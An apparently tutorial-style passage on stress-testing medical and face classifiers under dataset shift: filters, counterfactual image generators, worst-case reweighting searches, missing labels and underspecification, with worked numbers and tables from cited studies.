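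Simulated fog and snow are no use for testing an X-ray classifier, so Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, used five filters that relate to how a device takes a picture: brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the middle tones. They applied each filter at six severities to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. On the X-rays, AUC mostly stayed steady, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold changed, especially for convolutional networks such as DenseNet-121.

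A filter that pushes most scores in the same direction can cause more errors without changing AUC. Suppose ill patients score about 0.7, healthy ones about 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If brighter images add 0.15 to every score, the ill still rank above the healthy, so AUC stays the same, but the healthy patients now score about 0.55 and the classifier flags them all. A team that reports only AUC would miss these false positives.

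### How severe the change should be

A brightness factor of 1.5 doesn't correspond to any particular scanner, so the tester has to decide how strong each filter can be before it destroys the information in the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The same severity level can also affect accuracy differently depending on the corruption. *SwordBench* found that the accuracy of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, dropped clearly starting at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only at severity 4 under shot noise.

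It would help if robustness at one severity carried over to the next, but often it doesn't. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of Gaussian noise to pictures of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, each level raised the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08. They trained many networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help on unfamiliar data. For each method they then took the three models that did best at level 4 and followed their accuracy upwards. Four of the results, in per cent:

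| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

The two kinds of ResNet-50 are practically tied at level 4 and more than 20 points apart at level 6, though the three ordinary models also differed a lot among themselves at level 6 (standard deviation 14.6 points). Among the small networks, the method that was slightly ahead at level 4 is well behind at level 6. Li and colleagues examined which parts of the digits two of the small networks relied on. Both methods work on clean digits, but the ordinary network used local details, which noise soon destroys, while the one trained with CAD used more of the overall shape.

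A tester should report the score at each severity, because an average over severities, such as the corruption error, can be the same for a classifier whose score falls gradually and one whose score drops abruptly.

Testers can't reliably set the severity by eye either. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator that turns random codes into small photographs. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the codes and tested them on pictures from regions that overlapped with it less and less. Accuracy fell steadily, even where people could hardly see a difference. Training on randomly altered pictures helped, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%.

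Knowledge of the clinic can narrow the range of image changes to test. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) use language-model agents that collect details of the planned use from the user and then debate which filters and strengths are realistic. In one debate about skin pictures, an agent proposed JPEG quality settings as low as 65. The other agent cited the user's description of the images as "roughly the same quality", and they settled on 85 to 95. When the system audited a melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. A person still needs to check such an audit, because the system's plain-language summary gave the miss rate as one in three melanomas, while a sensitivity of 0.47 means that the classifier misses more than half.

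### How a generative model changes the scanner

A new scanner changes several properties of an image at once, while even a well-chosen filter changes one property at a time across the whole image. A generative model can learn these combined changes from examples and use them to produce a counterfactual image, which is an estimate of how a patient's X-ray would have looked if another scanner had taken it.

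*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) describes the method. It treats a picture as x = f(u, pa), where pa ("parents") lists the known direct causes of the picture, such as the scanner, and u stands for everything else, including the patient's anatomy. Producing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer u from the picture and its known causes.
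2. Action: replace one cause, for example the scanner.
3. Prediction: compute the picture again with the same u.

Suppose we model only average brightness, and a Philips scanner contributes 60 units while a scanner from IDC, another manufacturer, contributes 40. (These numbers are invented.) If a patient's Philips X-ray has a brightness of 75, the other 15 units come from the patient. On the IDC scanner, the same patient's X-ray would have had a brightness of 55.

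Real pictures need a neural network in place of the subtraction. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) uses a hierarchical variational autoencoder on images including chest X-rays. The encoder compresses a picture into several layers of latent variables, which serve as u. The decoder rebuilds the picture from those variables and the listed causes. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises latent variables that carry more information than necessary. Since the decoder receives the scanner type separately, training discourages the latent variables from storing it, and changing the scanner type should change only the scanner's effect on the picture.

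Researchers have no true counterfactual to compare with, so they check for consistency instead. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard checks. Rebuilding an image with no change should return the original, as should changing an attribute and then changing it back. After an attribute is changed, separate classifiers should detect the new attribute and no change in the others.

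The last check matters most for a stress test, because if the generator removes signs of disease while changing the scanner, the tested classifier will do worse for a reason unrelated to scanners. Xing and colleagues trained this type of autoencoder on another chest X-ray collection and used it to change the patients' sex in the images. A separate classifier recognised the new sex in 98% of the images, but it agreed with the original label for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in only 67%. With three other types of generator, including their own, agreement was between 81% and 89%.

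### The X-ray and mammography experiments

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether generated images can be used to predict how well a classifier performs on real images from another scanner. They chose the hierarchical autoencoder because it had performed best in an earlier benchmark of counterfactual generators.

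The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and the classifiers had to detect pneumonia in adults. The mammograms came from EMBED, which has over 290,000 images, and the task was to sort breast density into four standard categories. Each collection had its own generator. The X-ray generator modeled scanner type and recorded sex as causes of the image, with no causal link between them, and the mammogram generator used scanner type alone. Neither generator was given the labels for pneumonia or density.

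The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Stammel and colleagues trained each with three random seeds because networks trained the same way can react differently to the same shift. They trained each X-ray classifier on a single group, such as images from Philips scanners or images of male patients, and tested it on the opposite group. For combined shifts, they trained a classifier on, for example, images of male patients from Philips scanners and tested it on images of female patients from IDC scanners. They trained all the mammogram classifiers on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on images from three others.

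For the X-rays, the researchers measured average precision, which combines precision over all possible thresholds. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. A classifier that ranked patients at random would score about 0.06 at 6% prevalence and 0.02 at 2%. They therefore drew each real test set so that pneumonia and age groups appeared in the same proportions as in the classifier's own group. This left 2,542 real IDC images (153 with pneumonia) and 6,179 real Philips images (121 with pneumonia). For the mammograms, they matched the density categories and measured AUC, averaged over the categories. Every generated test set had the same size and mix of labels as the real one.

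For comparison, they also applied the five filters from Islam and colleagues, each at one fixed strength (for example, brightness at a factor of 1.5 and contrast at 1.7). Each classifier's real change in performance could then be compared with its change on generated images and its change under each of the five filters.

### How well the simulated changes matched the real ones

The table compares the generated pictures with the best filter for each kind of shift. Pearson's r is 1 when the simulated and real changes lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of results that the simulation puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The last column shows how often the generated pictures gave the right direction of change, up or down.

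| Shift | Results | r, generated | r, best filter | τ, generated | τ, best filter | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 27 | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

A high correlation doesn't mean that the sizes agree. A simulation that always showed half the real drop would have a correlation of 1. Stammel and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the simulated and the real change in the score:

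| Group or scanner faced | Generated pictures | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 (sharpness) |
| IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 (blur) |
| Male | 0.013 | 0.018 (brightness) |
| Female | 0.011 | 0.017 (gamma) |
| Philips, male | 0.003 | 0.016 (blur) |
| Philips, female | 0.008 | 0.011 (brightness) |
| IDC, male | 0.009 | 0.013 (brightness) |
| IDC, female | 0.032 | 0.083 (sharpness) |
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 (gamma) |
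| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 (contrast, sharpness or blur) |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 (gamma) |

The generated pictures had the smallest error in nine of the eleven rows, even though the comparison favored the filters by using the best one for each row, picked after the results were known. The brightness filter came within 0.013 for men on IDC scanners but was off by 0.118 for women on the same scanners, and a tester without the real pictures could not have known which result to trust.

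The change from Philips to IDC scanners is the oddest case, because real performance improved. The generated pictures reproduced the improvement and the filters didn't. Blur had a marginally smaller average error, but it would have told the team to expect no improvement. The generated pictures also suggest why performance rose. They show the same patients as the original Philips pictures, so the gain probably comes from how IDC pictures look and not from differences between the patients. (It could also come from the generator, if redrawing made pneumonia easier to see.)

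The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks because the results form two clusters. Performance fell in all or nearly all the moves to Philips scanners and rose in the moves to IDC, so a simulation that gets these two directions right will have a high correlation however badly it predicts the differences within each cluster. Kendall's τ, at 0.49, shows this more clearly. It means that the simulation put 114 of the 153 pairs among the eighteen results in the right order. Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare a classifier that moved to Philips with one that moved to IDC. If the simulation ordered all 81 correctly, it ordered only 33 of the other 72 correctly, which is no better than chance. The same calculation for recorded sex gives at least 49 of 72.

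Stammel and colleagues see the test as useful for comparing the robustness of models, but their results for X-ray scanners support a more modest use. A team can use the test to judge whether to expect a drop in performance, but probably not to judge which of nine similar classifiers will be most robust. The paper gives no significance tests because the pooled results share architectures, training procedures and test sets. The eighteen results also come from only two scanner changes, so they are much weaker evidence than results from eighteen different changes would be.

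In mammography, the generated images usually showed AUC changing in the right direction but understated the drop, especially for the Senograph 2000D. The filters hardly changed performance, and their estimates for that scanner were off by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real drop in AUC was probably near 0.04. The estimate from the generated images was off by 0.031, so it captured only a small part of that drop. A hospital that allowed a drop of up to 0.02 would have approved classifiers that exceed that limit on the real scanner.

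### What the test leaves out

Both generators were trained on images from every scanner in the experiments, including those absent from the classifiers' training data, but not on images from the test patients. The method can't predict the effect of a scanner missing from the generator's training data. It suits a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few with a confirmed diagnosis, which is common because diagnoses cost more than images.

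This also makes the comparison with the filters somewhat unfair. A brightness factor of 1.5 is the same whether the hospital is moving from Philips to IDC or back, so the filter could hardly imitate a change that helps in one direction and hurts in the other. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the right strength probably varies with the filter, the data and the model, and they present the filters as examples of common practice, not as the best possible predictors. A stronger baseline would adjust each picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness to match unlabelled pictures from the target scanner, as the generator in effect could. The experiments don't show how much of the generator's advantage would remain against such a baseline.

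Matching the labels removed label shift, which was large in PadChest. Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of the test pictures from one manufacturer and 2.0% of those from the other. That difference alone would halve the precision of the disease classifier in the earlier example. A hospital can see the combined effect of data shift and label shift by resampling the generated pictures to the prevalence it expects.

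Average precision and AUC don't depend on a threshold, so these results also can't show whether the classifier would raise too many alarms on the new scanner. Islam and colleagues found that alarm rates can change while AUC stays the same. To check for this, the tester only has to run the classifier on the same generated images at the old threshold and count the alarms.

Results from changing a patient's recorded sex should be interpreted cautiously. The generator learns whatever distinguishes pictures of men from pictures of women, and Stammel and colleagues point out that this may include differences in how the pictures were taken. If a classifier does worse on "female" versions of male patients, the cause may be anatomy or the imaging procedure.

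Generated images also allow paired comparisons. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers for pleural effusion on data in which the disease was linked more and more strongly to the direction of the X-ray beam. They then redrew each test image as if the beam had come from the other side. This changed 11% of the predictions when the training data had no artificial link and 47% when the link was strongest. AUC on the real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a poor indicator that the classifiers had come to rely on beam direction.

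Xing and colleagues have also reduced the amount of data the generator needs. They trained it on one large collection of chest X-rays, then adapted it to another using only 5% of the second collection's training images. It succeeded in changing the view in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%. They didn't try this with scanner type, but if it works, a hospital could begin testing soon after a new machine arrives, while the old one is still in use.

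## A face classifier and the search for the most damaging small shift

In the scanner tests, the hospital knew which machine it was moving to, but often a team knows only roughly what might change. A company that classifies photographs of faces may expect its users to get older and to wear glasses more often, without knowing by how much or in what combination. It can state a range of plausible shifts and search it for the one that raises the error most, which testing a few scenarios might miss. If the classifier meets its requirement under that shift, it should meet it everywhere in the range.

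Such a search may try thousands of shifts, and nobody can collect new photographs for each one, so the tester reweights the photographs already in the test set.

### Importance weights

Suppose half of 1,000 test photographs show people smiling. The classifier gets 4% of the smiling faces wrong and 16% of the others, so its overall error is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The company now considers using it on passport photographs, where perhaps 20% of people smile. An importance weight is the new probability of a case divided by its old probability. Each smiling face gets a weight of 20/50 = 0.4, and each of the others gets 80/50 = 1.6. The expected error is then

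0.5 × 0.4 × 4% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 16% = 13.6%

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss after the shift is the average of w × ℓ over the original distribution, where w is the weight. The correction for a rarer disease applied the same kind of ratio to the classes.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because some photographs count for more than others. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this loss. The mean squared weight here is 1.36, so 1,000 weighted photographs are roughly as informative as 1,000/1.36, or 735, unweighted ones. The loss is much larger when a rare attribute becomes common. If smiles went from 5% to 50%, each smiling face would have a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would be 190.

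Weights also multiply when several attributes change. If eight independent attributes each shift from 50% to 20%, the effective sample size of 1,000 cases falls to about 85. A single continuous variable can reduce it even further. If age follows a normal distribution and its mean moves by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls to 368, and if the mean moves by two, it falls to 18.

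### Shifts as changes to causal mechanisms

Searching for the most damaging shift requires a precise definition of the allowed shifts. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe shifts as changes to causal mechanisms, the rules that generate each variable from its causes. Their first example is a classifier that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and any test result. The order itself helps predict the disease, because doctors test ill patients more often. A new testing policy would change the probability of an order given age and disease, but not the patients' ages, how common the disease is, or what the test shows when someone takes it.

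To represent such a change, Thams and colleagues add a number to the log-odds of an order:

P_δ(order | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + s(disease; δ))

η is the old log-odds, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. The tester chooses the function s, which equals zero when δ does. If s = δ₀ + δ₁ × disease, where disease is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, then δ₀ raises or lowers testing for everybody and δ₁ adds another change for the ill.

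Log-odds make changes to common and rare events more comparable. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% may be plausible, but adding them to 0.01% rarely is. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 60% probability to 80% and a 0.01% probability to only 0.027%.

The robustness set contains every shift whose δ stays within a stated limit, usually a maximum length λ. The tester wants to find the highest expected loss in this set. The method needs only the recorded variables and the classifier's loss on each test case.

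It matters which mechanism the tester changes. If a tester changed the share of tests among ill and healthy patients and ignored age, the reweighted patients could become older or younger on average. A new testing policy can't change the patients' average age, so the calculation would give the worst-case loss for a shift that no policy would produce.

### Replacing the search with a quadratic

Computing the reweighted loss over a grid of δ values and keeping the highest is easy with two parameters, but with the 31 in the face experiment, trying ten values for each would take 10³¹ calculations. A program that repeatedly moves to a nearby δ with a higher loss can stop at a local maximum. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known that works in every case.

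Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the original data with a second-order Taylor expansion:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g holds the slopes and the matrix H holds the curvatures. The tester computes both from covariances in the original data, without weights. For one attribute W with frequency p and no recorded causes, g is the covariance of the loss with W, and H is the covariance of the loss with (W − p)². If W has recorded causes, the tester computes each covariance among cases with the same values of those causes, then averages the covariances.

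For the smiling faces, g is 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.16) = −0.03, and H is zero because exactly half the people smile. The approximation is good for small shifts but can give impossible values for large ones. Reducing the share of people smiling from 50% to 20% means δ = −1.39, and the predicted error is 14.2%, against an exact value of 13.6%. Reducing it to 5% means δ = −2.94, and the predicted error is 18.8%, against an exact value of 15.4%. The second prediction is impossible because the error would be 16% if nobody smiled.

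Maximising a quadratic inside a ball of radius λ is a well-studied problem called the trust region problem, and specialised programs solve it quickly even when the quadratic has several peaks. For continuous variables, the quadratic estimate also has lower variance than reweighting. Thams and colleagues work out a simple case in which the mean of a normal variable moves by δ standard deviations. The variance of the reweighted estimate grows like δ² exp(δ²), and that of the quadratic estimate grows like δ⁴. At three standard deviations, their formulas make the reweighted estimate's variance more than 800 times larger. For binary variables, reweighting with a given δ usually works well.

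### The face experiment

For their main experiment, Thams and colleagues chose a classifier that predicts gender from a picture of a face. Researchers often use this task to study bias, though the team doesn't endorse it. The pictures came from an image generator trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. With the generator, the team could produce new pictures under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy.

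Each picture had nine yes-or-no attributes: male, young, bald, moustache, lipstick, glasses, narrow eyes, smiling and mouth slightly open. Thams and colleagues set the probabilities themselves. Youth and gender influenced most of the other attributes, and smiling influenced the eyes and mouth. They let the probability of every attribute except gender shift separately for each combination of its causes, which gave the 31 parameters. They then fitted only the final layer of a ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs, using 12,000 generated pictures, and searched for damaging shifts using 1,000 more. The limit on δ was λ = 2.

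They repeated the search on 100 test sets. The shift with the median accuracy among the 100 had these five largest changes:

| Attribute | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | Older women | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Bald | Young men | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Bald | Older men | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Lipstick | Young women | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Lipstick | Older women | 95.3% | 92.1% |

All five weaken a link between gender and appearance, which suggests that the classifier relied on baldness and lipstick. The full shift also made glasses more common among young and older people. Glasses were not linked to gender in this data, so they presumably made faces harder to classify.

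Accuracy under this shift fell from 91.2% to 87.4%. The quadratic had predicted 84.4%, so it correctly predicted a drop but overestimated its size. Thams and colleagues also tried 400 random shifts of the same length, and none lowered accuracy as much.

They compared the quadratic search with a standard optimiser that maximised the reweighted loss directly. The quadratic search found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 test sets and took 0.01 seconds on average instead of 2.14. They then raised λ. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

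| λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| 8 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

The estimates in the last column are far too low because, with 1,000 pictures and 31 parameters, some shift will put enormous weight on a few pictures that the classifier happened to get wrong, and the optimiser finds that shift. Reweighting worked much better when it was used only to evaluate shifts found with the quadratic. Its average error was then about two percentage points even at λ = 10. Searching with the quadratic and evaluating with reweighting is therefore the best of these combinations, although above λ = 6 searching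 with reweighting found somewhat more damaging shifts. Most of the remaining estimates are also slightly too low, and a tester could probably reduce this bias by searching on half the pictures and evaluating on the other half.

This was a favourable test because the attributes were exactly right, the causal graph was known, and the same generator made the pictures before and after the shift. With real photographs, somebody would have to label the attributes, and older bald women would differ from young bald men in ways the listed attributes don't cover. The experiment shows that the search can find a damaging shift when somebody has correctly described the range of shifts to search, but it doesn't test whether people can do that.

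### The worst subpopulation of a given size

It is difficult for a doctor or a regulator to set a limit on 31 log-odds. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) needs simpler inputs. The user names the variables that may shift and those whose distribution must stay fixed, then chooses a subpopulation size, such as 40% of the test set. The method finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss under these conditions.

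The size of the subpopulation limits how much more common any type of case can become. A subpopulation of 80% allows a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, while one of 20% allows a factor of five. In the smile example, suppose the user lets smiling shift, holds nothing fixed and asks for the worst 80%. The method keeps all 500 unsmiling faces and 300 of the smiling ones, which gives an error of (80 + 12)/800 = 11.5%.

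The method selects cases by their expected loss given the recorded variables. If it instead selected the cases the classifier got wrong, the worst 20% for any classifier with 80% accuracy would consist only of its mistakes, and the test would not measure the effect of a shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues first train a model to predict the loss from the variables that may shift and those that stay fixed. For each kind of case, a second model estimates the cut-off above which the predicted loss belongs to the worst share. They fit both models on one part of the data and apply them to another, then use the observed losses to correct errors in the predictions. This yields a confidence interval as well as an estimate.

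Holding some variables fixed changes which subpopulation is worst. When all the inputs of a diagnostic model could shift, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the original patients, but the ages hardly changed when only test orders could shift.

Their clinical experiment used 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. The classifier was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, with 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. For the stress test, they held out 10,000 patients, kept demographics and sepsis status fixed, and let the pattern of test orders shift.

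They then checked the answer at Hospital B, which had similar patients but ordered tests for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The testing rate in the worst subpopulations of Hospital A's patients reached 23% when the subpopulation made up 39% of those patients. The estimated accuracy at that size was roughly equal to the real accuracy at Hospital B, which lay well inside the 95% confidence interval. The estimate from Hospital A's data was therefore a useful warning about a real hospital. But this is one comparison between two hospitals in the same network. A worst case is also only a lower limit on accuracy, so accuracy at Hospital B could have been much higher without contradicting the estimate, and the close match may be partly luck.

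As the worst subpopulations got smaller, the link between a test order and sepsis weakened, so the classifier should do worse at hospitals that test nearly everyone than at those that test selectively. A second classifier, trained to be stable when testing patterns change, performed better on these subpopulations, and the difference was statistically significant in subpopulations of 10% or less.

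The original classifier was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every one of its own worst subpopulations. Subbaswamy and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the classifier is safe relative to the standard of care, because accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is this rare. The classifier could have beaten qSOFA just by raising fewer false alarms.

### How large a shift is plausible

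Thams and colleagues criticise using subpopulation size as a limit. In a small simulation of the laboratory example, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones, and the classifier is 75% accurate. Healthy patients who had the test and ill patients who didn't therefore make up 27% of all patients. A worst subpopulation of 20%, a seemingly moderate size, can consist entirely of these two groups, even though no hospital tests patients this way.

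With explicit parameters, a team can rule out such shifts by restricting them. When Thams and colleagues leave δ₀ and δ₁ unrestricted, the worst accuracy is 16%, again with all the healthy patients tested and none of the ill. When they keep δ₁ between −1 and 1, the worst accuracy rises to 50%, but in that case nobody gets a test. When they instead require testing to change for everyone together and let the overall testing rate fall from 50% to no lower than about 30%, the worst accuracy is 69%.

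The last figure is the most useful, but a team that dislikes a result can keep narrowing the range until the classifier passes. Thams and colleagues suggest showing experts the shift alongside the loss. It would be safer to show them the shift first, ask whether it could happen, and only then tell them how it affects accuracy.

The limit λ has no obvious meaning in the face experiment either. At λ = 2, the probability of one attribute could rise from 50% to 88% if nothing else changed, or 31 probabilities could each rise from 50% to about 59%. The classifier meets a requirement of 85% accuracy at λ = 2 but not at λ = 4, so the result depends on the limit chosen.

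Recent work on estimating treatment effects has the same difficulty. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that if the limit is smaller than the true shift, the real population lies outside the range, and collecting more data won't fix this. It recommends plotting the result against the limit and reporting the tipping point, the limit at which the conclusion changes. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) describes a related measure from 2023, the s-value, the smallest shift in the inputs that reverses the sign of an estimated effect. For the face classifier, the tipping point for a requirement of 80% accuracy is between λ = 4 and λ = 6. Reporting the tipping point avoids having to choose a limit in advance, but someone must still judge whether a shift of that size could happen.

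### When the test set doesn't cover the shift

Reweighting only changes how much each case already in the test set counts. The shifts that Thams and colleagues use never give a positive probability to something that had none. If nobody in the test set wears a surgical mask, no value of δ will show how the classifier handles masks. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events that occur in intensive care but never in an emergency department. Data from the emergency department alone can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

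Thin coverage is harder to notice. In the face experiment, a quarter of the people were older women and 4.7% of those were bald, so a test set of 1,000 pictures contained about 12 bald older women. The largest single change in the example shift depended on those few faces. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that estimates for very small subpopulations vary a lot, and that their models may smooth over rare cases with high loss, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

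*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that the old data determine P(Y|X) only for inputs that can occur in them. For any other input, the difference between the old and new P(Y|X) is undefined, so nobody can estimate it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing two populations only on inputs that both contain. If a model trained in West Virginia does worse in Maryland, the method attributes part of the drop to a different relationship between inputs and labels, measured only on the kinds of people found in both states.

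A team with unlabelled data from the new population can try to put an upper bound on the classifier's error there. *ODD* (2025) builds on a method that trains a second model, called a critic, to stand in for the worst possible true labels. The more the critic can disagree with the classifier on the new data, the higher the bound. ODD adjusts this method to account for where the old and new data overlap. The bound still depends on assumptions because the true labels are unknown.

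### Variables and labels that nobody recorded

Both search methods can shift only recorded variables. In the face experiment, changing the attributes doesn't simulate a new camera, which would change the images even if the attributes stayed the same. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can give false confidence if it leaves out important changes.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of such omissions on GPT-4.1. The old data were competition mathematics problems, and the new data were altered versions of them. They predicted performance on the altered problems by reweighting the old ones and adding a model of the loss. This method corrects only for differences that a numerical description of the text captures. The predictions were too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed the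 logic of a problem and not just its surface.

Lin and colleagues use the mean squared weight, which was 1.36 in the smile example, as their general measure of overlap. For the altered logic, most of the simpler language models they used to describe the problems gave a value of about 1.2. That would normally mean the two sets were almost the same, but those models didn't capture the difference. A high effective sample size can therefore mean either that the shift is small or that the recorded variables don't show it.

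Their remedy is to widen the estimate by an amount that depends on how strongly the missing variables could affect both the loss and the weights. A team can't measure that strength without labels from the new data, but it can get a sense of scale by hiding a variable it does have, such as age for the face classifier, and seeing how much the estimate changes. This assumes that the missing variables matter about as much as the hidden one.

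Labels can also be missing, because hospitals often learn whether a patient had a condition only if a doctor ordered the test for it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for missing labels and covariate shift together. The simplest version of their correction divides each labelled patient's usual importance weight by the probability that someone like them has a label. A patient with an importance weight of 1.6 and a 25% chance of having been tested would count 6.4 times. Their full estimator also predicts the loss for patients in the new hospital, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the weights.

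The estimator was tested on records of real patients from American intensive care units, with simulated outcomes so that the true answer was known. It had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the source hospital. Methods that corrected only for the shift or only for the missing labels could give misleading results, although in some hospitals one of them had about the same overall error as the estimator.

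In further simulations they broke the assumptions one at a time. Their estimator performed fairly well when some patients had little chance of a label or when the two populations overlapped less. But when an unrecorded variable influenced both testing and outcomes, or when P(Y|X) changed, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew. A team can't test for either of these two violations with the data it has. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar limit. If any kind of shift is possible, unlabelled inputs show how the features have changed, but they can't guarantee performance on each class. To get that guarantee, the team has to label some cases from the new population.

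### A worst case has no probability

The company can't infer from a worst-case accuracy of 87.4% how often accuracy would fall that low. The 400 random shifts suggest that it would be rare, because the search combines many small changes that all hurt accuracy, while in a random shift such changes partly cancel. If the loss changed in proportion to δ, a random shift of the same length in 31 dimensions would typically have about 1/√31, or 18%, of the effect of the worst one, and half of the random shifts would improve accuracy.

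To estimate the probability that a shift will make the classifier fail its requirement, a tester needs a model of how shifts arise. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a model that divides the population into many cells of equal probability and multiplies each cell's probability by an independent random weight with an average of one. A tester could draw thousands of such shifts and count how often the classifier fails. The resulting estimate is reliable only to the extent that real shifts behave this way.

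*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed two projects in which researchers repeated the same experiments at many sites. The differences between sites looked random rather than chosen to do damage. By the paper's measures, the shift in inputs was also usually at least as large as the shift in outcomes given the inputs. If this held for classifiers, a team could use the observed shift in inputs to set a limit on the unobserved shift in outcomes given the inputs. But those projects compared experimental effects, and photographs of faces or hospital records may not follow the same pattern.

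The random model also fails when somebody benefits from the classifier's mistakes. A person who wants to fool a face classifier can look for a combination of wig, glasses and make-up that works, and will keep using it. If a classifier has to deal with such people, the worst case is a better guide than the average over random shifts, even if the worst case would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

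## Models that differ only in their random seed

In the face experiment, the search for a damaging shift tested one trained classifier. The same network, trained on the same pictures with a different random seed, might have had the same test score but a different weakness. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed this possibility for a simple network with a random, untrained first layer. A small input shift chosen to harm one copy of the network roughly tripled that copy's squared error, while copies with other random weights did about as well as before.

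"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning", a 2020 study by forty researchers, most of them at Google, is usually cited for the idea of underspecification. Other researchers had already described sets of equally good models, under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". The Google study showed how much such models can differ in systems close to those in real use.

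### A set of equally good models

Let F be the set of classifiers that a given network can represent, and let P be the training distribution. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on that distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The near-optimal classifiers form a smaller set:

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε}

Here ε is a small tolerance that D'Amour and colleagues don't define formally. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many members of F*. Training and validation depend only on R(f), so they can't select for the member that will still perform well after deployment.

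Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days fits the counts, and so does a β of 0.25 with 20 infectious days. But about 5% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and about 48% under the second. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on where its search started.

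### Fifty copies of an image classifier

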